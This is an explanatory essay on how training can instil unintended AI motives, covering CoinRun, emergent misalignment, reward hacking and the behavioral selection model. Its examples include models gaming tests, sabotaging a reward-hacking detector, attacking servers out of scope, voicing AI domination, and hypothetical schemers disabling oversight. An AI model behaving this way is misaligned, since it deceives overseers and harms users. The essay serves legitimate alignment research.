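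An observer of the training could have named both possible aims, because getting the coin had always coincided with reaching the right-hand end. To choose between them, the observer would have needed to know which one such a network learns more easily.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way, on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than a goal of getting the coin.

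More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents made the mistake less often as the training levels became more diverse. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. Those agents went for the coin wherever it was, even in the other 80 percent of the level, where they had never seen it during training.

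This fits Pope's view that developers can correct a system by choosing better data. But the correction was easy because the researchers knew which two aims their levels failed to distinguish. The developers of a language model would first have to notice such a pair of aims, and their data may contain thousands of these pairs.

### What bad code taught a chatbot

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant provides code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers encouraged users to harm themselves or declared that AI should enslave humans.

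On eight questions chosen for the main test, the model gave answers like these about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the model did so about 6 percent of the time. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned.

One critic objects that the highest figures depend on hand-picked questions or on asking for answers formatted as computer code. A replication with Qwen-2.5, a model that anyone can download, found a rate of only 6 percent on the main questions. The criticism of the 20 percent figure is fair, but 6 percent is still far more than anyone would expect from training on bad code.

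*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers surveyed experts before publishing, and that the experts found the result highly unexpected. The experts were given a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. This is better evidence of what people expected than anything in the ice cream debate, because the experts didn't yet know which results were real. It still doesn't fully test forecasting, since they were judging results that somebody else had written down rather than predicting what a particular kind of training would do.

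Since then, some people have written that the result shouldn't surprise anyone. They reason that a language model has learned to imitate every kind of character in human writing, and that a programmer who secretly sabotages code is probably a bad person in other ways. The explanation is sensible, but they offered it only after the result was known.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. Owain Evans, in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the effect appears even in models never trained on human preferences, which is hard to explain if eroded safety training is the cause. He suggests that the fine-tuning rewards malice in code while nothing pushes the model to stay good elsewhere. He also says the effect is stronger in the newer GPT-4.1.

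*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another explanation, by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who find that different kinds of bad fine-tuning lead to a similar pattern inside the network. They argue that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution than behaving badly only in code, and fits the training data better. If so, the critic who stressed simplicity was right to ask which mechanism is simplest, and in this case it is general bad behavior.

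*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that nobody can yet choose between the explanations because researchers tested each one on different models and data. It also notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. So even an observer who had learned to expect bad training to spread would have trouble predicting how it would spread.

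### The same behaviour with different instructions

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. The two sets of insecure code examples differed only in the user's request, so someone who knew only that a model had learned to write insecure code couldn't have predicted what else it would learn.

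Researchers found something similar with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering the tests that check code instead of fixing the code. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of cases.

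The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that permitted cheating. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. One explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. The permission may have to be part of the training tasks, however. A 2026 study by Jose and Stastny found that first training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable doesn't prevent the wider misbehaviour once the model learns to hack.

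If rewards can teach values that nobody intended, developers might try to protect the values they want by teaching them first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. They included the cheeses because the original model had no such preference, so any change would be easy to see. They trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on example answers, and finally with rewards from another AI that judged whether its answers followed the rules.

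After the training, the model nearly always chose the listed cheeses and the American company, which the original model rarely did. Someone who knew about the training could therefore have predicted part of the model's ranking of cheeses, whereas no observer of human evolution could have predicted even part of how humans rank desserts. But the training didn't have all the intended effects. On one set of coding tasks, the trained models cheated about as often as the original, despite the rule against it. On a test of harmful behaviour, two of the three trained versions did slightly worse than the original.

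The researchers then rewarded cheating. They measured cheating with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the same training kept rewarding them for following the constitution. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those used in training, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". Training that rewarded rule-breaking also often weakened their preference for America.

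Including reasons for the rules in the constitution made little difference. One version had no reasons, in another the reason to follow the rules was that they were in the model's constitution, and a third derived four of the rules from the fifth, the good of America.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for breaking rules may have contributed to recent incidents outside such experiments. In one incident, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, although they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. An observer would have needed to know which rules the agents had learned and whether their training had ever rewarded breaking them.

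### Several motives with the same score

In late 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and a colleague proposed a general way to reason about such cases, called the behavioral selection model. In this model, training is a competition between patterns of thought inside the system. A pattern spreads if training strengthens it because of the actions it causes, so that it still influences what the system does when people use it. To predict a system's motives, one asks which patterns would do best.

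Several kinds of motivation would do equally well in training. *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) describes three families. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely connected to it, for its own sake. A schemer wants something else in the long run, and performs well in training because that will give it power later. A kludge is a collection of narrower urges, such as flattering users and writing code that passes the particular tests, that together earn a high score. A squirrel's urge to hide nuts would belong in a kludge.

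All three can behave identically in training, so the rewards can't distinguish between them. What decides is how likely each was to arise in the first place, which Mallen calls the implicit priors. In simplified form, if *P*(*m*) is how likely training is to come across a motive *m*, and *S*(*m*) is how well that motive scores, then

$$P(m \mid \text{training}) \propto P(m)\,S(m).$$

In an invented example, training sometimes rewards cheating, so a system that wants to do its tasks honestly scores only a quarter as well as the others:

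| Motive | Likelihood before training | Relative score | Likelihood after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task honestly | 80% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Get reward | 8% | 1 | 20% |
| A kludge of urges | 8% | 1 | 20% |
| Gain power later | 4% | 1 | 10% |

The training made honesty less likely but did not change the relative likelihoods of the other three motives. If the developers removed every opportunity to cheat, all four motives would score the same, so training would not change their likelihoods. Permission to cheat could have a similar effect, since an honest system could then cheat without disobeying anyone. This may be why the extra line in Anthropic's instructions worked so well.

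AI systems with the same training scores may behave differently once they have more options. A system with a patchwork of urges suited to its training is unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan in unfamiliar circumstances. A capable reward-seeker might look for new ways to control its own reward, and a schemer might disable human oversight. An observer who knew only the scores could not tell which of these to expect.

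Mallen gives some reasons to expect one motive rather than another. A single goal that applies everywhere is simpler than a long list of urges, and training may strengthen it more often because it is useful in more situations. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its distant goal, and be ready to stop performing well when it doesn't. The model never uses that readiness during training, so it may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

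One commenter doubts that wanting reward simplifies much of what a system has to learn, since a system that wants to do well on tests still has to learn how to do well on each of them. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so for now the model mainly lists the possibilities.

Some experiments could narrow the list. For example, developers could truthfully offer a system control over its own training inside an isolated computer and see what it does. A system that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, while a schemer should refuse to avoid exposing itself. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and training systems to pass the test may teach them not to believe it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later article, says that the misbehaviour of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking.

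*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original proposal, says that the model leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could turn out to be the main influence on them. The model also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from other people and not from selection in the ancestral environment, and the follow-up predicts the same for AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with each other. Their motives would then keep changing after training, so a complete record of training would not be enough to predict them.
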